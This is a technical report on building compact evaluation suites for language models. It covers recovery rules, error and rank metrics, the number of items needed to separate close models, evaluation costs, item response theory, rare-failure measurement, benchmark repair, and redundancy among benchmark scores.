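# Choosing compact evaluation suites that preserve information about model capabilities

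## What a compact evaluation suite is and why people build one

A compact evaluation suite is a small set of test questions, or of whole tests, used in place of a larger collection to measure what an AI model can do. Developers score language models on dozens of tests of mathematics, programming, science, office work and other subjects. The results overlap heavily. For example, a model that does well on one hard mathematics test usually does well on another. Running every test therefore produces much of the same information several times. With a compact suite, a tester runs a fraction of the tests and uses the results to estimate the remaining scores.

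An *item* is one question or task. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, and a *suite* is a collection of benchmarks run together. In this report, a *compact suite* is any of the small evaluation sets that researchers call coresets, sets of anchor points or micro-benchmarks.

### A small example

Suppose five models, A to E, have each attempted an invented benchmark of six items. A 1 marks a correct answer.

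| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Full score | Average of items 2, 4, 5 | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83.3 | 100 | 75.0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 0 | 25.0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 25.0 |

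The block of ones and zeros is a *response matrix*, with one row per model and one column per item. The average of each row is that model's full score. A table of such averages, with one row per model and one column per benchmark, is a *score matrix*. Real score matrices are far larger and mostly empty. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled only 7.6% of the cells. Merging near-duplicates and dropping the sparsest rows and columns left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with still only 23.3% filled. The paper's prediction method, BenchPress, works on that smaller matrix.

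Suppose a tester can run only items 2, 4 and 5. The tester needs a *recovery rule*, a calculation that turns results on those three items into an estimate of the score on all six. The simplest rule averages the three results. A better rule also uses the five models' results on the other items. The tester counts the correct answers on items 2, 4 and 5, then adds one point for item 1, which all five models solved, half a point for item 3, which three of them solved, and nothing for item 6, which none solved. Dividing the total by six gives the estimate in the last column of the table. *Source models* are the models whose past results the tester uses to choose the items or set the recovery rule. The *target model* is the new model to be evaluated.

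The *mean absolute error* measures how accurate the estimates are by averaging the size of the gaps between estimated and full scores. For the plain average, the gaps are 16.7, 0, 16.7, 33.3 and 16.7 points, so the mean absolute error is 16.7 points. For the adjusted estimate, every gap is 8.3 points, so the mean absolute error is also 8.3 points.

The *explained share of variance*, or R², compares the estimates with a lazy alternative, which is to give every model the average score of past models:

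$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{full} - \text{estimated})^2}{\sum (\text{full} - \text{average})^2}$$

R² equals 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than using the average full score every time, and it can be negative. In items rather than percentages, the full scores are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Their average is 3, and their squared gaps from it give a denominator of 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. The squared errors of the plain average add up to 7, so its R² is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. Those of the adjusted estimate add up to 1.25, so its R² is 1 − 1.25/10 = 0.875.

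*Rank correlation* measures only how well the estimates preserve the order of the models. Kendall's version is the number of pairs of models that the estimates put in the right order, minus the number they put in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Of the ten pairs in the table, eight are in the right order, none are in the wrong order, and two (B with C, D with E) are tied, so the coefficient is 0.8. Spearman's version, the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks, gives 0.95 for the same data. Both recovery rules get identical rank correlations because the adjustment shifts and squeezes the estimates without reordering them. The estimated scores can therefore be quite inaccurate even when the rank correlation is high.

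Papers differ in which of these they report, and some use others. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) adds the root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large misses. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report the median absolute error, which a few very large misses barely change, so a median of 4.6 points is not equivalent to a mean of 4.6 points.

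All the figures for the adjusted rule also overstate its accuracy, because the rule was built from the same five models it was tested on. A fair test needs target models that weren't used to build it. Suppose a sixth model, F, solves all six items. The adjusted rule estimates its score at 75%, the highest estimate it can give, which is 25 points too low. Item 6 separates F from A, but past results give no basis for keeping it, because its column in the response matrix is all zeros.

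### The general problem

Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers, write the problem in a form general enough for nearly all of them. Let $U$ be the units of the full evaluation: usually items, but possibly human judgments or whole benchmark runs. Running every unit yields outcomes $Y_U$, and an aggregation rule $G$ turns these into the full result, $\theta_{\text{full}} = G(Y_U)$. The cheaper evaluation runs only a subset $S$ of the units and feeds the outcomes, with any side information $Z$, into a recovery rule $R$, so that $\theta_{\text{comp}} = R(Y_S, Z)$. The aim is

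$$L(\theta_{\text{comp}}, \theta_{\text{full}}) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{while} \quad C_{\text{comp}} < C_{\text{full}},$$

where $L$ measures the difference between the two results, $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the tester will tolerate, and $C$ is cost. In the example $S$ holds items 2, 4 and 5, and $Z$ is the response matrix of the source models. With a tolerance of 10 points the adjusted rule passes on A to E and fails on F.

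The full benchmark's score also varies. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that randomness in a model's answers can shift it by 1 to 3 points between identical runs, and that a change of testing software can shift it by more than 5. A tolerance much smaller than these shifts means little for a single run. Ling and colleagues also distinguish compression from benchmark repair, in which people remove faulty questions and accept that the scores will change.

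Cost needs the same care as error. For $K$ target models, Ling and colleagues add up the cost of building the compact suite, of refreshing it, and of each run:

$$C^{(K)}_{\text{comp}} = C_{\text{build}} + C^{(K)}_{\text{refresh}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} C_{\text{run},k}$$

One setting that Bowyer and colleagues use has 30 source models and a compact suite of 5% of the items. If the tester has to pay for full runs of all 30 source models, and each compact run costs 5% of a full one, the suite saves money overall only from the 32nd target model onward, even if it is never refreshed. If the source results are already public, it saves money from the first target model, which is why much of the literature relies on public leaderboards.

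There are three ways to save.

*Fewer items within a benchmark.* In 51 of the 119 papers, the tester fixes a subset of a benchmark's items in advance. Ten of these papers choose items using only sampling rules, such as random sampling, or the items' content. Another 26 use the responses of earlier models, as in the example. The other 15 first collect some easily obtained information from the target model, such as its answers to a short probe, and use it to choose the items.

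Fourteen papers reduce a suite of several benchmarks jointly. Some choose items from across the suite. Others, including BenchPress, run a few whole benchmarks and predict the scores on the rest, or replace a benchmark that is expensive to run with cheap items from elsewhere.

In 36 papers, items are run one after another, and the results so far determine what happens next. Of these papers, 21 focus on which item to run, often using item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing, and 15 focus on when to stop. Testing a clearly weak model this way takes few items, but comparing two nearly equal models may take almost all of them. The drawbacks are that runs have to wait for one another and that different models take different tests.

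The remaining 18 papers study redundancy and reliability without necessarily offering a method of their own.

### What evaluation costs

The cost of running an evaluation depends mostly on what each item involves. On older benchmarks, an item is a question with a short answer. Even so, Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that HELM, a broad suite that Stanford researchers released in 2022, cost $85 to $10,926 for each model behind a paid API and took 540 to 4,200 GPU-hours for each open model.

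Agent benchmarks cost more because each item is a task that the model works through in many steps, using tools. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs such benchmarks under shared conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. The average was under two dollars an attempt, but one pass through GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, cost up to $2,829. PaperBench, which requires an agent to replicate twenty machine learning papers, costs about $9,500 for a single agent. These prices cover only one attempt at each task, and an agent's results can vary widely from one attempt to the next. Hugging Face estimates that running the leaderboard's full set of evaluations eight times would cost roughly $320,000.

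Suites that track the newest models have moved the same way. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines ten weighted scores in its Intelligence Index, and the June 2026 version gave more weight to agent tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that running it cost $3.25 per task for Claude Fable 5, $1.78 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Decoder reported that a full run on Claude Fable 5 cost $9,940. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists $6.24 and 19.2 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The firm had changed the index by then, so the higher price per task does not establish a trend.

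Evaluating a model also takes many runs. Zeng and Papailiopoulos count 40 rows of language benchmarks in the release report of Qwen3.5 and 43 benchmark rows in that of Kimi K2.5, and they note that published scores are a small fraction of the evaluations behind a release. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and test them to see whether training is going well. The research group EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each of the 16 models in its Pythia family, 2,464 in all. Running 40 benchmarks on each checkpoint would take nearly 100,000 runs. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) warned in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that evaluating checkpoints can cost more than pretraining. Slow evaluations also delay decisions, since researchers cannot make an informed change to the training until the results arrive, as Bowyer and colleagues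 observe.

The shortage of time may be the worse problem for outside safety testers. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now get days rather than weeks with a model before its release, while good benchmarks of security skills are becoming too expensive to build.

Compact suites cut costs by the smallest factor on the benchmarks that are most expensive to run. According to Hugging Face, testers can cut compute by a factor of 100 to 200 on question-and-answer benchmarks and still rank models correctly, but only by a factor of 2 to 3.5 on agent benchmarks. No general compression method exists for benchmarks in which each evaluation trains a new model.

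### Where the idea came from

The factor of 100 to 200 comes from Perlitz and colleagues, who introduced the problem as "efficient benchmarking" in August 2023. They took the HELM results of 37 models on 16 core scenarios, which are roughly benchmarks, with 65,000 items in total. To simulate other choices HELM's designers might have made, they drew scenarios or items at random a thousand times, recomputed the model ranking each time, and checked how much it changed.

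Perlitz and colleagues concluded that testers should cut items and keep all the scenarios. A tenth of the items in each scenario gave almost the same ranking as the full set, and one in 400 still sorted the models into the same rough groups. First place was uncertain even with every item included. The choice of scenarios mattered much more than the number of items. A different and equally reasonable set of 16 scenarios would quite likely have produced another ranking and another winner.

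The Flash-HELM procedure uses more compute on higher-ranked models. It first estimates a new model's rank from a sample of 20 items, and stops if the model is clearly too low for its exact position to matter. Otherwise it goes on to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally all items. On seven models that the analysis had not used, the ranks were close to those from the full suite, with up to 200 times less compute.

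A month later, *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) replaced random items with chosen ones. It clustered items for which confidence in the right answer was correlated across the source models, kept the central item of each cluster, and weighted that item by the cluster's size. Using between 1 and 30 such items ranked 87 model-prompt combinations on six language-understanding benchmarks better than using random items did. Vivek and colleagues intended the method as a quick signal during development and said it should not replace the large benchmarks. They also reported that it failed for some target models, depending on which source models they had used.

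Most of the 119 papers in the survey by Ling and colleagues, which covers work up to August 2026, date from 2024 or later. Fourteen of them reduce whole suites, and several of these skip entire benchmarks, which Perlitz and colleagues advised against. The conflict is partly due to different methods. Perlitz and colleagues recomputed the ranking from the remaining scenarios without filling in the missing ones. BenchPress and similar methods predict the missing scores from relations among past models' results, and a new model may not follow those relations.

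## What it means to preserve information about capabilities

A compact suite can reproduce one result of a full evaluation but not another. A tester may want a model's full score, the ranking of many models, the difference between two models, an estimate of ability, a profile of strengths and weaknesses, or the frequency of rare failures. These goals require different items and very different numbers of them.

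### What a subset keeps and what it loses

In the earlier invented benchmark of six items attempted by models A to E, items 2, 3, 4 and 5 put the five models in the right order, but the plain averages are 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0, so every gap between neighbouring models grows from 16.7 points to 25. The adjusted estimate from items 2, 4 and 5 is fairly close to every full score but does not distinguish B from C. Item 4 alone correctly puts A ahead of B but wrongly puts C ahead of B.

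The recovery rule matters as much as the items. For these five models, a tester can get every full score exactly by counting the correct answers on items 2 to 5, adding one for item 1 and dividing by six.

A compact suite can preserve a model's overall score but include too few items from some subjects to show the model's strengths reliably. Suppose a suite has 900 mathematics items and 100 programming items, and a model solves 80% of the mathematics and 40% of the programming, for a full score of 76%. A random draw of 100 items contains about ten programming items. The *standard error*, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is then about 4 points for the full score but 15 points for the programming score. Drawing 50 items from each subject cuts the programming error to 7 points, but the plain average of those 100 items is around 60%, so the tester has to weight the subjects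 by their size in the full suite to estimate the full score of 76%.

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the model's previous answers. It is designed to give each model items it has about an even chance of solving, because those narrow the estimate of its ability most. A weak model and a strong one may therefore both answer half their items correctly, so percentages alone can't be used to rank them. The tester can still tell them apart by the difficulty of the items each one received.

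### Telling two close models apart

Rank correlation combines easy comparisons with hard ones, so it can be high even when a suite can't distinguish similar models. For example, 100 models might fall into ten groups of ten, with wide gaps between groups and almost none within them. A compact suite might rank the groups perfectly but order the models within each group by chance. Of the 4,950 pairs of models, it would correctly order all 4,500 that span two groups and about half of the 450 within a group. Kendall's coefficient would be about 0.91, although the suite holds no information about how models in the same group compare. A developer choosing between two versions of one model usually needs to compare models as similar as those within a group.

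The number of items such a comparison needs depends on the size of the gap and on how often the two models disagree. Suppose two models disagree on 20% of items: the better one alone is right on 12%, and the other alone on 8%, which makes a gap of 4 points. Score each item +1 if only the better model solves it, −1 if only the other does, and 0 if they both succeed or both fail. The average of these values is the gap, δ = 0.04, and their variance is

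$$\sigma_D^2 = 0.20 - 0.04^2 = 0.1984, \quad \text{so} \quad \sigma_D \approx 0.445.$$

With $n$ randomly drawn items the standard error of the gap is $\sigma_D/\sqrt{n}$. On 100 items that is about 4.5 points, more than the gap itself. Statisticians conventionally call a gap significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The expected gap reaches that size at

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.445}{0.04}\right)^2 \approx 480.$$

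Even then the tester has only an even chance of a significant result, since the observed gap falls below its expected value about half the time. An 80% chance, which statisticians call 80% power, takes a further 0.84 standard errors:

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.445}{0.04}\right)^2 \approx 970.$$

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) derives the general formula, of which this is one case. The normal approximation behind the formula gives the following chances for the same two models.

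| Items that both models answer | Standard error of the gap (points) | Chance that the better model scores higher | Chance of a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.9 | 67% | 7% |
| 100 | 4.5 | 82% | 15% |
| 250 | 2.8 | 92% | 29% |
| 480 | 2.0 | 98% | 50% |
| 970 | 1.4 | over 99% | 80% |

The calculation assumes that both models answer the same items. If each model received its own random sample, and their accuracies were 62% and 58%, 80% power would require about 2,350 items per model, because one sample could be harder than the other. Kotawala found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one across 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models.

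Full benchmarks often fail to meet the same standard. For 11 of those 40 pairs, the full benchmark had too few items to detect the gap shown on the leaderboard with 80% power. The same was true of four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of six once Kotawala allowed for the similarity of items within a subject. A subset can't preserve a difference that the full benchmark doesn't establish, so at most it can reproduce the order in which the full benchmark happened to rank the two models.

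Reproducing that order is easier. Kotawala treats a benchmark's items as a sample from a larger population of possible questions, so uncertainty remains even after every item has been tested. But a tester who cares only about the result on this benchmark faces less uncertainty as the share of items tested grows. In the example above, testing 100 items from a 500-item benchmark gives a standard error of 4.0 points instead of 4.5, and testing all 500 gives zero.

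### How well very small benchmarks order pairs of models

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured how often compact versions of a benchmark rank two models in the same order as the full benchmark. They used public results for 366 models on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and for 470 models on MMLU-Pro, the reasoning collection BIG-Bench Hard, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In each of 50 trials, they randomly split the models into source and target models, built compact versions of 10 to 1,000 items using four selection methods and two kinds of random sampling, and checked each version's ordering of pairs of target models against the full benchmark's.

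Their summary measure, the *minimum detectable accuracy difference*, is the smallest accuracy gap on the full benchmark at which the compact version ranks two models correctly at least 80% of the time. This standard is lenient. For the two models in the worked example, about 100 random items would be enough to meet it, roughly a tenth of the number needed to detect a statistically significant gap with 80% power.

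With ten items, no method could reliably order models less than 3 points apart on MMLU, 3.5 on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard or 6.5 on GPQA. The best method at that size was Anchor Points, the clustering method of Vivek and colleagues, and the others did much worse. The smallest difference that tinyBenchmarks, which clusters items using item response theory, could detect on BIG-Bench Hard was 16 points with 10 items, 4 points with 100 and 1 point with 1,000. With about 250 items, every method could detect a difference of 2 points, and random sampling did as well as the others.

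The results also support the warning about rank correlation. With ten items, Anchor Points had a Kendall coefficient of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and only 0.43 on GPQA, but the detectable difference was 6 points on both. Accuracies ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard and from 21% to 45% on GPQA, so BIG-Bench Hard had many more pairs of models that were easy to rank, which raised its coefficient. Score error can also mislead. With 100 items from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points estimated individual scores less accurately than random sampling did, yet its detectable difference was smaller. This can happen because an error that raises both models' estimates by 5 points doesn't change their order.

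Models of similar size often have close scores. Yauney and colleagues studied 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, the detectable difference was at least 5 points for every method, and 51% of the pairs were within 5 points of each other. With 1,000 items, it was 2 points for most methods, but 21% of the pairs were still closer than that. A compact suite may order many of these pairs correctly, but less than 80% of the time. The results probably overstate how well the selection methods would work on new models, because the study split its models at random, so the target models resemble the source models more than a new generation would.

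### When a partial run of agent tasks supports a decision

*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) examines how much of an agent benchmark a tester has to run before concluding that one system beats another by a chosen margin. Huang replayed completed public records in random order, 500 times per comparison on most benchmarks, and applied a decision rule after each fraction of the tasks. The rule resamples the tasks seen so far. It leaves the comparison unresolved unless at least 95% of the resamples fall on the same side of the margin as the observed result and every group of tasks, such as those from one software repository, appears in roughly the same proportion as in the full benchmark.

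A fraction counts as sufficient if the rule wrongly declares a winner in at most 5% of the cases without one, misses at most 5% of real winners, almost never decides before covering the task groups, and leaves at most 25% of comparisons unresolved. The smallest sufficient fractions varied enormously:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Any lead counts | Lead must exceed 5 points | Lead must exceed 10 points |
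|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (operating apps through code) | 585 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| tau-bench (serving simulated customers) | 278 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | about 500 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite (repairing software) | 300 | none up to 95% | 55% | 35% |

After a quarter of the tasks, the rule already met the targets for errors and coverage on both SWE-bench sets, but it left 56% of comparisons unresolved on Lite and 94% on Verified. A report that gave only the error rate would have made these partial runs look excellent by hiding the unresolved comparisons.

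Huang's rule is itself part of the reason so many tasks are needed. When Huang relaxed the coverage requirement by one task per group, 75% of SWE-bench Lite was enough to settle which system was ahead. The resampling also doesn't account for how few tasks remain. Suppose one system leads by ten tasks after 285 of 300, and the two disagree on 20% of tasks. The lead is only 1.3 standard errors, so the rule leaves the comparison unsettled, although the last 15 tasks are very unlikely to reverse the lead. The high percentages are therefore upper bounds on what a better rule would need. The tau-bench figures are also based on only four systems.

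Running the cheapest tasks first worked badly. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks cost 11.5% as much as the full run but never covered the required mix of domains. When Huang forced a decision from them anyway, those tasks missed four of the five leads above 5 points, including both above 10.

### Average accuracy or latent ability

Researchers disagree about whether the score is the right thing to preserve. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that every reported score presupposes a theory of capability, which evaluators usually leave unstated. Reporting average accuracy amounts to using *classical test theory*, in which an observed score is a true score plus random error and every item counts equally. In *item response theory*, capability is an unobserved quantity that governs a model's chance of solving each item. Items differ in difficulty and in *discrimination*, which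 is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability.

Two models with equal accuracy can differ in ability when items differ in discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of solving an item rises with ability. For example, a suite might have four equally difficult items, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. If model P solves only the two high-discrimination items and model Q solves only the other two, both score 50%. Under the usual logistic model, the ability estimate depends on the summed discriminations of the solved items, which are 4 for P and 1 for Q. The most likely abilities are +0.86 for P and −0.86 for Q, on a scale where a model of ability 0 has an even chance of solving each of these items. P's failures are only weak evidence of low ability, because strong models fail low-discrimination items nearly as often as weak models do.

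*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proof that the total score contains everything the answers reveal about ability only when all items discriminate equally between stronger and weaker models, a condition known as the Rasch model. A tester who treats the average score as a complete summary of ability is therefore assuming equal discrimination.

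Equal accuracy on two tasks can reflect different levels of ability if one task has harder questions. Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight language tasks and used item response theory, which accounts for question difficulty, to estimate ability. They found that one Qwen model had the same accuracy on a word-category task as on a sarcasm task, but a higher estimated ability on the word-category task, whose questions were harder. Accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike, though item response theory separated some models that accuracy could not.

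The case for accuracy is mainly that it is simple. Jo and Wilson consider the view that benchmarks are engineering tools, which need only be quick to run and track later performance. They reply that averaging still requires a judgment about which variation is noise, and that people reuse scores to make claims well beyond engineering. Accuracy also does not depend on which other models the tester has seen, whereas item parameters are estimated from those models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that calibrating items from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than calibrating them from large samples of people. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. The estimation methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes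 ranked models unreliably when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. On this evidence, accuracy is the safer target when every model answers the same items, and estimating ability justifies its extra assumptions when models answer different ones.

Testers can also measure several skills instead of a single ability. In a *cognitive diagnostic model*, each item requires particular skills, and the tester estimates how well the evaluated model has mastered each one. Jo and Wilson fitted two diagnostic models of this broad kind to the same answers. The one that included world knowledge as an extra skill, which could account for failures on some tasks, produced markedly higher estimates of social reasoning. A profile of strengths therefore depends partly on which skills the tester assigns to each item, and a compact suite that preserves the profile under one assignment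 can lose it under another.

### Rare failures

Rare but serious failures barely change an average score. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. On one problem, with a majority vote over 16 answers, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of variants and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.0614%, 2.4 times as often. Both models were more than 99.9% accurate. A random sample of 100 variants would estimate either score almost perfectly, but about 94% of such samples would contain no failure by the worse model. Measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million random samples.

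But the failures were concentrated. On another problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues used early failures to learn which inputs were risky, sampled those more often, and weighted the results to correct for the oversampling. In the best case this took 156 times fewer runs. Without the weights, accuracy on such a sample would make the model look far worse than it is. The method needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few.

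*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports predicting the overall performance of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks from 1% to 3% of the questions. However, a subset that small could match a model's average score while omitting the few requests that lead it to do something dangerous.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) notes that once models reach about 95% on a benchmark, people tend to blame the remaining errors on wrong labels and ambiguous questions, though some of those errors may be real model failures.

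### Compression and repair

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists four ways an item can be faulty: its answer key is wrong, its grading is unsound, its wording allows several answers, or it tests a skill other than the intended one. Compression has to reproduce the effect of such items on the full result, whereas repair removes or corrects them.

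Reproducing a benchmark's results can conflict with measuring capability accurately. About 5% of the items in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, are invalid. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom of a group of models on the original version and second from the top on the revised one. A compact suite that perfectly preserved the original ranking would also have ranked DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom.

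Response matrices help find the faults. Truong and colleagues flagged items on which success correlated weakly or negatively with success on the rest. In nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the flagged items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that 81% of the items its method flagged were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

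A repaired benchmark can differ from the original without being better. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) discusses BenchMarker, an auditing tool for multiple-choice questions. Filtering out badly written items changed model rankings more than random filtering did, but the surviving items may also have differed in content and difficulty. When language models rewrote flawed items, BenchMarker detected new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revisions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used item response theory to build small benchmarks that agree better with human preferences. Because these benchmarks have a different target, a tester cannot judge them by their error against the original full score.

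A selection method can also remove a benchmark's errors by accident. A tester who keeps only items that separate strong models from weak ones will discard many items with wrong answer keys, and the estimates will move away from the original scores. The tester can also discard valid items this way. Truong and colleagues show that when a benchmark draws on several skills, a valid item that depends on an unusual skill can correlate negatively with the others, as an item with a wrong key does. Someone has to read the item to find out whether its key is wrong.

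## Why benchmark scores overlap

A benchmark is *redundant* to the extent that other benchmarks predict how models score on it. A tester can skip a benchmark without losing much only if the benchmarks already run predict its scores. Redundancy also depends on which models the tester wants to compare. A benchmark can be almost entirely redundant across every model released since 2019 and still be hard to predict among the strongest models of a single year.

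### How to measure redundancy

Suppose $M$ models all have scores on $N$ benchmarks. Benchmarks differ in their averages and spreads, so analysts first standardize the scores. They subtract each benchmark's mean and divide by its standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from the mean. If $s_{mj}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $j$, then

$$z_{mj} = \frac{s_{mj}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad r_{jk} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} z_{mj}\,z_{mk}.$$

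$r_{jk}$ is the correlation between benchmarks $j$ and $k$. It is 1 when the two columns of standardized scores are identical and 0 when they have no linear relation. The *correlation matrix* $R$ contains $r_{jk}$ for every pair of benchmarks.

A tester who has run only benchmark $k$ can predict $z_{mj}$ as $r_{jk}z_{mk}$, which explains a share $r_{jk}^2$ of the variance. For a set $A$ of benchmarks, Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, writes the explained share as

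$$R^2(j\mid A) = R_{jA}\,R_{AA}^{-1}\,R_{Aj},$$

where $R_{jA}$ lists the correlations of benchmark $j$ with the members of $A$, $R_{Aj}$ is the same list as a column, and $R_{AA}$ holds the correlations among those members. This is a natural measure of redundancy. For example, suppose a physics benchmark correlates at 0.8 with each of two chemistry benchmarks. Either one alone explains 64% of its variance. If the chemistry benchmarks are near-duplicates, with a correlation of 0.9, the two together explain only 67%. If they correlate at 0.5, they explain 85%.

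One score can be predictable from others without predicting them equally well in return. For example, if two benchmarks are uncorrelated and have equal variance, their scores determine their average exactly, but the average explains only half the variance of each.

To describe the overlap in a whole matrix, researchers usually turn to *principal components*. A principal component is a weighted sum of the standardized scores. The first component has the weights that make this sum vary most across models, given that the squared weights add up to 1. Each later component does the same, but must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. In matrix terms, the weights are the eigenvectors of $R$, and the variances of the components are its eigenvalues, $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_N$. The eigenvalues add up to $N$, so component $k$ accounts for a share $\lambda_k/N$ of the variance. If the first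 $K$ components account for nearly all of it, then

$$z_{mj} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} t_{mk}\,w_{jk},$$

where $t_{mk}$ is model $m$'s value on component $k$ and $w_{jk}$ is the weight of benchmark $j$. In that case $K$ numbers per model reproduce its whole row of the score matrix, at least roughly.

The *rank* of a matrix is the number of components needed to reproduce it exactly. Because of noise, real score matrices have close to the highest rank their size allows, so researchers report an *effective rank* instead, which they calculate in different ways. Some count the components needed to reach 90% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses the participation ratio, $(\sum\lambda_k)^2/\sum\lambda_k^2$, where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the variance of the largest component.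 If three benchmarks all correlate at 0.8 with one another, their correlation matrix has eigenvalues 2.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the first component holds 87% of the variance. The 90% count is then 2, the participation ratio is 1.32 and the stable rank is 1.15.

### How many dimensions researchers have found

The early studies borrowed *factor analysis* from research on human intelligence. It resembles principal component analysis, but its factors explain only the variance that benchmarks share, and the rest is treated as noise or as specific to one benchmark. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied it to 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variance. The factor model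 fitted poorly by the usual standards, which is unsurprising with only 29 language models.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, narrowed 3,862 models from a public leaderboard to 591 reasonably distinct ones and analysed their scores on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking intelligence tests. They had expected four separate abilities under a general one, but that statistical model failed. The version that fitted had a general factor, which explained 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. (Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite this result as 85%, but the published paper gives 66%.) The 12 tests were less varied than their number suggests, because nine came from MMLU and the three knowledge tests correlated with one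 another at 0.98 or more.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that three principal components explained about 97% of the variance in benchmark scores. They interpreted the first as general capability, the second as reasoning, with high weights on mathematics and coding, and the third as programming. The analysis covered only seven benchmarks, so there could be at most seven components.

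Larger and more varied collections need more components. Smola counted how many it takes to reach 90% of the variance in three matrices:

- two for the 57 subjects of MMLU, with complete results for 5,452 models;
- six for 56 tasks that test text-embedding models, with results for 263 models and 77.3% of the cells filled;
- eight for 114 benchmarks merged from nine leaderboards, with 118 models and 31.2% of the cells filled.

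MMLU's subjects share one multiple-choice format and differ mainly in topic, so about two components would be expected. The merged matrix is the best guide for choosing a broad suite, although its correlations are less certain because most of its cells are empty.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos nevertheless conclude that their matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks is effectively rank 2. They have two kinds of evidence. They hid known scores, filled in the matrix using different numbers of components, and got the smallest errors with two. They also looked at blocks of the matrix with no missing scores, where they could calculate the components directly:

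| Benchmarks in the block | Models | Largest component | Two largest together | Least that two could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 50% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 29% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 33% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 40% |

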